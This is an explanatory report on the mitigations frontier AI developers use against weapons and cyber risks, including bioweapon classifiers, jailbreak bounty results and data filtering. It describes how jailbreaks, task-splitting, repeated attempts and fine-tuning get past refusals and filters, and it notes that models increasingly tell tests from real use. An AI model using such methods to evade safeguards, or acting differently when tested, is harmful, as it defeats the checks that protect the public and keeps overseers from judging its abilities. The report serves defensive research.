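# Expanding the risk mitigations available to frontier AI developers

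## What a risk mitigation is and which kinds developers use now

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their models write software, answer expert-level questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network, and a model acting on its own could cause harm without being told to. Developers have fairly few ways to reduce these risks, which are called mitigations. They can train the model to refuse requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict and monitor its users, protect it against theft, or withhold it from release. Expanding the available mitigations means developing new ones and finding out how well the existing ones work.

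A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm from an AI model. The idea comes from ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes mitigating a risk from transferring it to someone else, as with insurance, and from accepting it, since neither of these makes the harm less likely or less severe. A safeguard is a mitigation built into the model or the service around it, such as refusal training or a filter. Postponing a release is therefore a mitigation but not a safeguard. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place.

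In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and research groups, and sorted them into four categories and 23 subcategories. Of these, 248 concern governance and oversight, such as board structure and protection for whistleblowers, and many others concern documentation, disclosure and auditing. A good whistleblower policy makes a company more likely to learn that its filter is failing, but it doesn't replace the filter. Saeri and colleagues also found that frameworks use the same terms differently. For example, "red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points, involves different people and activities from one framework to the next.

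Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from having the model. Companies measure it against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For cyberattack, Amazon counts only uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large developers. Uplift measured against a fixed baseline accumulates as models improve. If the baseline moves to include what rivals already offer, each new model may add little uplift even as the total danger grows.

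### Six categories of risk

The most discussed risk is that a model could give someone trying to make biological or chemical weapons the expert advice they lack. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Models can also aid cyberattacks by finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The report cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders want the same ability so that they can repair the flaws first, which makes defensive requests hard to tell apart from malicious ones.

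Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. By December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) was referring to "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months". Automated AI research, in which models do the work of expert AI researchers, is dangerous mainly because it speeds up the development of other abilities, so a dangerous one may arrive before anyone has prepared for it. Manipulation covers large-scale persuasion and deception, for instance to interfere in an election.

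Theft of model weights is harmful mainly because it gets around most of the protections against the other harms. The weights are the numbers that make a model work, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals.

Company policies cover some of these risks much more often than others. Of the twelve policies METR compared, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, but METR lists manipulation for only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's.

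### How a threshold policy works

Anthropic (2023) published the first frontier safety policy, which it calls a Responsible Scaling Policy, and has since rewritten it. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Such policies began as voluntary documents but are now partly mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind.

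Each policy usually centres on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its mitigations. A developer could instead base the trigger on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on a direct estimate of risk, which would be more useful but which nobody can make reliably. The Frontier Model Forum presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise between the two. The thresholds are still vague, because several companies define them by "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Forum concedes that developers have to decide for themselves what that means.

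In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky described the underlying logic as an "if-then commitment". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain mitigations must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or even development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, the capability is advising a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do these things should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

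Such a commitment is attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign it alongside people who think such models will never arrive, since the second group expects it to require little more than some testing.

This testing is difficult. Karnofsky writes that the ideal test would give determined and reasonably talented people without relevant expertise the model, some basic equipment and a moderate budget, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead have people do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat to see where the advice helps most. More often they give the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model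 that fails them is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers therefore leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the threshold, which is why several added safeguards in 2025 without having shown that a model had crossed any threshold.

After testing a model's capabilities, the developer makes a second assessment. It applies mitigations, tests how well they hold up, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. This second assessment is the weakest part of the process. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, a public authority sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI company largely sets its own standard, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating the decision before release. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often omit the safety margin specified in the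 European Union's Code of Practice. This margin allows for tests that understate a model's ability and mitigations that work less well than expected.

A further limit is that even a scrupulous developer can apply only the measures that exist. Karnofsky's commitment specifies an outcome, that a determined user will fail, but not how to achieve it. When Karnofsky wrote, reliable refusal was an unsolved problem, with no guarantee that anyone would solve it in time. A developer that reaches a threshold without an adequate measure can stop, or it can go ahead and call the remaining risk acceptable. Competitors and investors make stopping difficult. More and better mitigations would make the choice less stark.

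In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which its policy requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring, alignment research and security, and presented these safeguards as guiding the pace of development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the policy at the same time and that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing.

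### Five kinds of mitigation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) gives the most convenient overview of the mitigations available to developers. It sorts those that the Forum's members use or study into five kinds.

Capability limitation means trying to build a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. For example, a developer might remove papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, or try to remove the knowledge after training, which is called "unlearning". However, a user can restore the knowledge by training the model further or pasting the missing documents into the conversation, and a capable model may infer some of it from related harmless material.

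Behavioural alignment changes what a model does with its knowledge without removing that knowledge. The developer trains the model on examples until it declines, for instance, to write ransomware. The same methods shape how a model behaves when it works on its own. According to the Forum, such training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying ability, and a few dozen harmful examples in later training can undo it. Users can also get around it with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse.

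In detection and intervention, a classifier separate from the model scores each request and each answer, and the service blocks those that score as dangerous. The classifier can be another language model with a written instruction to look for harmful content, which is easy to set up but expensive to run on every message. A classifier trained for the purpose costs less to run but takes longer to build. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's internal calculations instead of its text, is the cheapest to run but generally needs retraining for every new version of the model. With any of these, the developer has to balance missed dangerous requests against false positives, the legitimate requests that the system wrongly blocks.

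Access control limits who can use a model and what the model can access. A developer may release a new model to vetted security professionals before everyone else. The Forum also counts sandboxing as access control. Sandboxing means running a model in an environment cut off from the internet or from sensitive systems.

Finally, a developer can support defences outside its own company. It might help companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, so that someone with instructions for making something harmful still cannot get the DNA needed.

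The Forum deliberately left out organisational security and governance. The five kinds therefore exclude protecting weights from theft and deciding to delay, although a threshold policy relies on both.

The Frontier Model Forum's list dates from June 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. Since then, the Forum's *Publications* page shows only reports and briefs on narrower topics, and its February 2026 cyber report repeats the same five kinds. Bengio and colleagues instead divide technical safeguards by stage, into those that make the model safer, those that monitor and control it in use, and those that keep track of AI models and their output in the world at large. Most of what they list fits among the Forum's five kinds, but tracing and hardware-level monitoring fit badly. Tracing includes watermarking generated images and working out which model another model descends from. Hardware-level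 monitoring is meant to verify what computations are running on the hardware.

The evidence about these mitigations has changed more than the list of them. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of jailbreaks has been falling but remains relatively high; one public contest collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which undermines the capability assessments that threshold policies depend on. In 2025 the Forum considered the effect of filtering training data uncertain on its own and treated it as something to combine with other measures, whereas Bengio and colleagues now find it promising even for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Forum's cyber report, published the same month, still calls capability limitation largely experimental. These judgements are compatible, because filtering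 appears to work best on broad domains of knowledge that a developer can remove entirely, and it is hard to see how one would remove attack skills from a model that has to be good at programming.

### Design, guards and warnings

Safety engineers rank mitigations. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety standards, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. On a paper shredder, a slot too narrow for fingers is safe design, a switch that cuts the power when somebody lifts the lid is a guard, and a sticker with a crossed-out hand is information. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the ranking follows this order because protection inherent in the product is likely to last, while even a good guard can fail or be deliberately bypassed, and people ignore warnings.

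Ziosi and colleagues apply this ranking to frontier AI by ordering mitigations from the training data through the model and the surrounding system to the ecosystem. In this scheme, capability limitation comes closest to inherently safe design, at least when it works on the training data. Detection and most access controls are guards. Behavioural alignment is harder to classify. It is built into the weights, so it looks like part of the design, but the dangerous ability remains and a jailbreak can bring it out, so in practice it functions as a guard. Sandboxing, by contrast, can make the design itself safer in one respect: a model with no internet connection is safer for as long as the separation holds. Ecosystem support includes both information for users, such as published documentation about a model, and guards run by other organisations, such as DNA screening.

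Most current safeguards are therefore guards, and developers have made the least use of the one kind that resembles safe design. The Forum noted in 2025 that developers relied more on measures applied after deployment because they could implement and assess these more reliably.

The ranking transfers imperfectly to AI, so this may not be a failing, though an engineer from another industry might call it one. The shredder with the narrow slot still shreds paper, but a model that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens is less useful to somebody developing a vaccine, because the hazard and the function partly depend on the same knowledge. Developers can also loosen a guard for a hospital or tighten it after an incident, whereas a gap in the training data affects every user. Ziosi and colleagues add that evidence so far suggests developers can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model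 through its training data, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity, so nobody can assume in advance that the highest-ranked measure will work best.

A positive argument for guards is that a developer can use several at once. Bengio and colleagues call this defence in depth and compare it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice has holes, but there may be no hole that goes all the way through the stack. They also compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops an infectious disease alone. The argument is a serious one, because much of public health works this way and no single perfect safeguard is available.

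How much protection layered mitigations give depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose that refusal training, a filter and a monitor each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If a request that gets past the first has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, one in forty gets through, which is 25 times as many. There are reasons to expect some overlap. The classifier may be another copy of the same model, with the same blind spots, and breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking steps can defeat both refusal training and filters. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a script that sends a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, unless somebody notices and closes the account. Layers that work in different ways,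 such as a filter on the model and a check on who is buying laboratory supplies, should do better than several versions of the same check.

Filters, monitoring and user checks run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect against someone who steals the model's weights. Karnofsky notes that anyone who holds the weights may also be able to undo the refusal training. Defences outside the company still help after a theft, and so does having kept certain knowledge out of the model, until someone trains it back in.

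## Filters that block help with biological weapons

Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its stronger Claude models to block answers that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It introduced them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. They are probably the most developed safeguard in use, and Anthropic has published a lot about how it builds them, how often they fail and what they cost.

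The filters' design depends on an assumption about the attacker. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic expects the main danger to come from people without expert training, who would need months to make a biological weapon and would have to ask for guidance dozens of times. Such people cannot tell good advice from bad, so they need a model that answers nearly every question accurately and in detail. A trick that gets past the filters once is of little use to them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the original study of the method, defines a "universal jailbreak" as an approach that gets detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic built the filters mainly to prevent these jailbreaks. The filters would protect less well if a novice could get a usable plan in one long session, and Anthropic concedes that it has no confident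 view on whether that is possible.

### How much a model helps a novice

Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had a model with its safeguards removed scored 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger protection at 2.8 times the control group's score, and Opus 4 reached 2.53 times. The result was hard to interpret because the reported margin on Opus 4's score, 13 points either way, extends past the threshold, and all the participants still made critical errors. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the need for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include the classifiers.

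Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that the danger in 2025 was smaller than written exercises suggested, perhaps because so much laboratory skill comes only with practice. It is less reassuring about the danger now, because a trial with 153 people can miss a moderate effect and the models have improved a great deal since.

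The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without its help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

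### How Anthropic makes the classifiers

The process starts with a written list of what the model may and may not help with, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the published example for chemical weapons, allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list needs the allowed topics because without them a classifier tends to flag anything near the subject as dangerous.

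Anthropic then uses models to generate its training examples. A version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse writes questions for every item on the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Anthropic expands the set by translating and rewording the examples, adding known jailbreaks, and using a model to generate new attacks. It also mixes in many harmless questions from contractors to limit false positives.

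Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers, both of which are language models. The input classifier scores the user's question. The output classifier's task is harder because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token (a word or part of a word), this classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer.

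Sharma and colleagues had to train the output classifier for a setting where a single high score permanently ends the answer. At the start of training, they count the estimate at each token separately, which makes learning stable. They then gradually shift to counting the highest estimate so far, because that determines whether the answer is stopped.

Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5% on a public set of longer conversations.

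### The study of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and the best-known results come from different ones.

Human attackers tested the first, a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered them. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with Claude's answer without safeguards. The participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. The most successful participant, across all their reports, answered six questions in similar detail to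 that model.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it could never have been a product.

For the second version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. They tested it on computer-generated jailbreaks for ten questions about chemical weapons. 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, and under 5% succeeded with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

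These results are good evidence that filters can work. But the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was unusable, and no human attackers had targeted the usable one. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, well above the 0.38 points in the study's summary.

In the study, refusal training alone did very little to stop people who were trying to get around it. On a random sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

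### The successor system

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a new round of attacks on the older design. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours of work. The first group of testers had found none, which was encouraging but did not show that none existed.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the two classifiers with a single one that scores the answer together with the question, because some answers are recognisably dangerous only in that context. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute needed, they added a lighter classifier in front that passes on only suspicious exchanges. Its false alarms do little harm because it never refuses anything itself.

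In the final version, a linear probe does this first check with almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

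| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | User requests refused | Computing cost, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

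The clearest achievement is the lower cost, which gives developers little reason to reject the filter as too expensive. Combining a probe with a classifier also suits defence in depth, which depends on layers failing independently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the two are less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so one is more likely to catch what the other misses.

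The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one may be partly luck. The two-stage design without the probe also held up in the reward programme, where no single jailbreak got it to answer all eight questions in detail, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the original study's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

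### Eleven months with the filters off

The other ASL-3 protections for models in use mostly support the classifiers. According to the February Risk Report, Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. It hires firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. It also exempts some customers from the filters when their work requires it, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. Anthropic had also planned to use slower, more accurate classifiers to examine past conversations, but gave this lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on.

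As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against these classifiers. It had been prepared for one to be available on up to one day in five. Participants in the reward programme and outside testers had found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. It judged the resulting risk of catastrophe to be "very low but not negligible".

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported on a gap that Anthropic had disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of them could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors lacked checks that would have stopped even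 the less sophisticated attackers covered by Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. So there was probably little misuse, if any, though this depends on how well the model searched.

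No test of the classifiers could have revealed this failure, because a vulnerability rate per thousand attempts applies only to traffic that a classifier checks. Sharma and colleagues found a smaller version of the problem in 2025. A programming error let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. They recommended testing the whole deployment as well as the classifier. Anthropic did compare its filters across its own servers and those of Amazon and Google by sending the same prompts to each. That check is sensible, but a developer also needs a list of every way anyone can reach the model.

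### The cost to biologists

In June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic extended its filters from a narrow range of weapons-related questions to most of biology and chemistry. It had become more concerned about well-resourced attackers who might want help with advanced research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the model underlying Fable 5 outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy relies on viruses of this kind, but the ability to make such predictions could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

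When the filter catches a question to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, and the service tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as well as attempts to copy the model. But it happened most of the time for people who worked in biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests were triggering the filter, that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and that the over-blocking had become a running joke.

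Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the filter that August. Over several weeks it rewrote the constitution, consulted experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. As a precaution, Anthropic still blocks some questions that are very probably harmless. It also blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so biologists cannot use Fable 5 for professional research.

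Filters that block help with biological weapons produce false positives for two reasons, and better engineering can reduce only the first. A classifier may mistake a question about a blood test for something dangerous, and more precise rules and examples make such mistakes less common. But some legitimate work overlaps with dangerous work. For example, a researcher making a live vaccine and an attacker planning to release the pathogen both have to grow it. If they send the same question, no classifier can tell them apart by its text.

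Because attackers are rare, nearly all the requests a filter blocks may be harmless. Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous. A filter that blocks 0.05% of requests will stop 500 in every million, of which at most one is dangerous. That may be acceptable when the one request could contribute to a pandemic, especially if the other 499 people get an answer from a slightly weaker model. The disruption is much greater for a laboratory that needs the stronger model every day.

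### BioTIER and the problem of dated results

All these figures come from Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has built an independent test called BioTIER, with 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates and divided into three tiers of risk. The highest tier, Catastrophe Avoidance, covers a narrow set of topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern covers potentially risky work that verified researchers should be able to discuss. Related Biology covers harmless questions, including some close to the boundary.

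SecureBio derives two scores from these prompts. BioTIER-refuse is the share of prompts in the two riskier tiers that a model refuses, and BioTIER-permit is the share of Related Biology prompts that it answers. Either score alone would be misleading, since a model could get a perfect BioTIER-refuse score by refusing everything.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a first round of results in which almost every model answered almost every harmless prompt. The lowest score was 75%. The models that refused the most hazardous prompts did somewhat worse on harmless ones. Their mistakes were mostly on questions closely related to a dangerous topic, where one would expect a cautious developer's models to make them.

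SecureBio then began to repeat the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that scores changed even when a model's name stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% on November 5, while its refusal score stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7's refusal score fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, while its score on harmless prompts, already very high, rose slightly. Earlier, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone from refusing 46% of hazardous prompts to refusing 74%.

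In all three cases, the pattern of refusals suggested that the filters around the model were responsible. For instance, Gemini's refusals at first came from the model itself, but later almost all of them came from a separate classifier that blocked the request.

Developers usually describe their safeguards in a model card, a document that they publish when they release a model. SecureBio's results suggest that readers should treat this description as a measurement made on a particular date. If someone had tested Opus 5.5 in late October and advised biologists to avoid it, that advice would have been partly out of date within a week. The change in Grok 4.7 is more worrying, because the share of hazardous prompts that got past its safeguards rose from about one in nine to one in five, and users could not have learned this from a model card published at launch. If a developer's policy requires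 safeguards of a certain strength, a test at release cannot show that the developer still meets the requirement three months later.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic let through many more harmless questions while still blocking almost as many hazardous ones, so the stricter filter had been blocking many people for little benefit, at least as measured by BioTIER. But BioTIER uses a fixed set of prompts, so it can't show whether the stricter filter had also been stopping more jailbreaks.

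### How far a developer can rely on filters

The best argument for filters is that a developer can change them quickly. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter within about two months of launch without retraining the model, and it can likewise change the filter in response to a new jailbreak. It can also apply different filters to different people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces one model under two names. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has weaker ones and is available to biomedical research organisations by application. Giving verified researchers this kind of access is the most promising answer to the overlap between medicine and weapons, because it uses information about the person when the text of a question is not enough to show its purpose.

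A developer can weaken a filter as easily as strengthen it, on purpose or by mistake, and people outside the company will often not notice. The contractor platforms and Grok 4.7 both illustrate this drawback.

Attackers can also get around filters, although doing so now takes considerable effort. If an expert needs 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak, finding one is a serious obstacle for the novice Anthropic had in mind but a minor one for a state laboratory. How much a given block rate reduces the chance of an attack therefore depends on the attacker, and estimating the reduction requires a separate risk model.

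Experts are also harder for filters to stop for other reasons. Anthropic (2026) reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it had disrupted several kinds of malicious use of Claude, including biological misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* indicates that some of the people Anthropic blocked were scientists. A scientist can check the model's answers and doesn't need step-by-step guidance through a long project. Help with one difficult problem may be enough, and the question may look like ordinary research.

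In February 2026, Anthropic had not extended its filters to cover all the uses that might help experts develop novel weapons. It warned that doing so could seriously hold back beneficial research in the life sciences, and it did not know whether any way of making the risk very low would justify that harm to society. Four months later it blocked most of biology on its best public model, and two months after that it began to allow some of it again. This was reasonable given the uncertainty, but Anthropic has not found a lasting answer to whether making the risk very low is worth the harm to research, and verified access is still at an early stage.

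Even a very good filter offers no protection once a model is stolen or its weights are released. Those cases require other safeguards, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

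## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. Because it protects the model itself instead of the service around it, it can still help after someone has copied the weights. The most thorough public test of this idea is an August 2025 experiment on biology.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on an ordinary collection of web text and the others on the same collection without its documents on dangerous biology, so almost any difference between the models had to come from removing those documents.

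A training collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the first filtering step has to use little computing power on each one. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model draw up a list of terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subjects they wanted to remove. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the collection, stayed in. The rest were flagged, and the team tried a stricter and a milder way of handling them. The stricter one deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the total in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase with more specialised text. The milder one did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and returned nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

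To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone making a weapon would need to know. The unfiltered model scored about 50%. Random guessing gives 25%, but always picking the longest answer gives 46%, so they made two harder versions. One is still multiple-choice but leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other makes the model judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they also scored below the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, lowered scores further. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

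The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout the run of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. This is a large relative improvement, but the run took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can manage a hundred steps can almost certainly manage more. They suspect that good training text is harder to get than computing power. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. The team did not measure how good the text needs to be, so this is mostly a hopeful guess.

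Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop models from using such information, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks. But no combination withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that contained the relevant information.

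This weakness matters more with some attackers than with others. As O'Brien and colleagues note, someone who has found the right paper could read it without a model. A novice might still want it explained, though. The weakness may even be useful when a model runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can connect verified researchers to a database of the missing material and keep it from everyone else.

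O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. They found no convincing benefit. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology often went up, possibly because even wrong text familiarises a model with a subject's concepts, which helps it guess.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

The main alternative to filtering is unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge after training. RMU, a leading method, changes the model so that dangerous text produces a meaningless pattern in its internal calculations, while other text produces nearly the same pattern as before. This disrupts the model's ability to retrieve the stored facts when asked, but may not erase them. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

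In one experiment that supports this well, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the suppressed knowledge returned. The articles had not taught the models that knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after training on the same articles. For them to gain it, someone has to supply the facts and train the models on them.

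Experiments differ widely on how much harder filtering is to undo than suppression. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Undoing RMU took 13 million tokens of fine-tuning, while undoing data filtering took 85 to 92 million, about seven times as many. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine as a harmless stand-in and found a much smaller advantage for ordinary filtering. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing ordinary filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. All these studies favour filtering, but a developer could not use them to predict how much fine-tuning a frontier model would need to regain the filtered knowledge.

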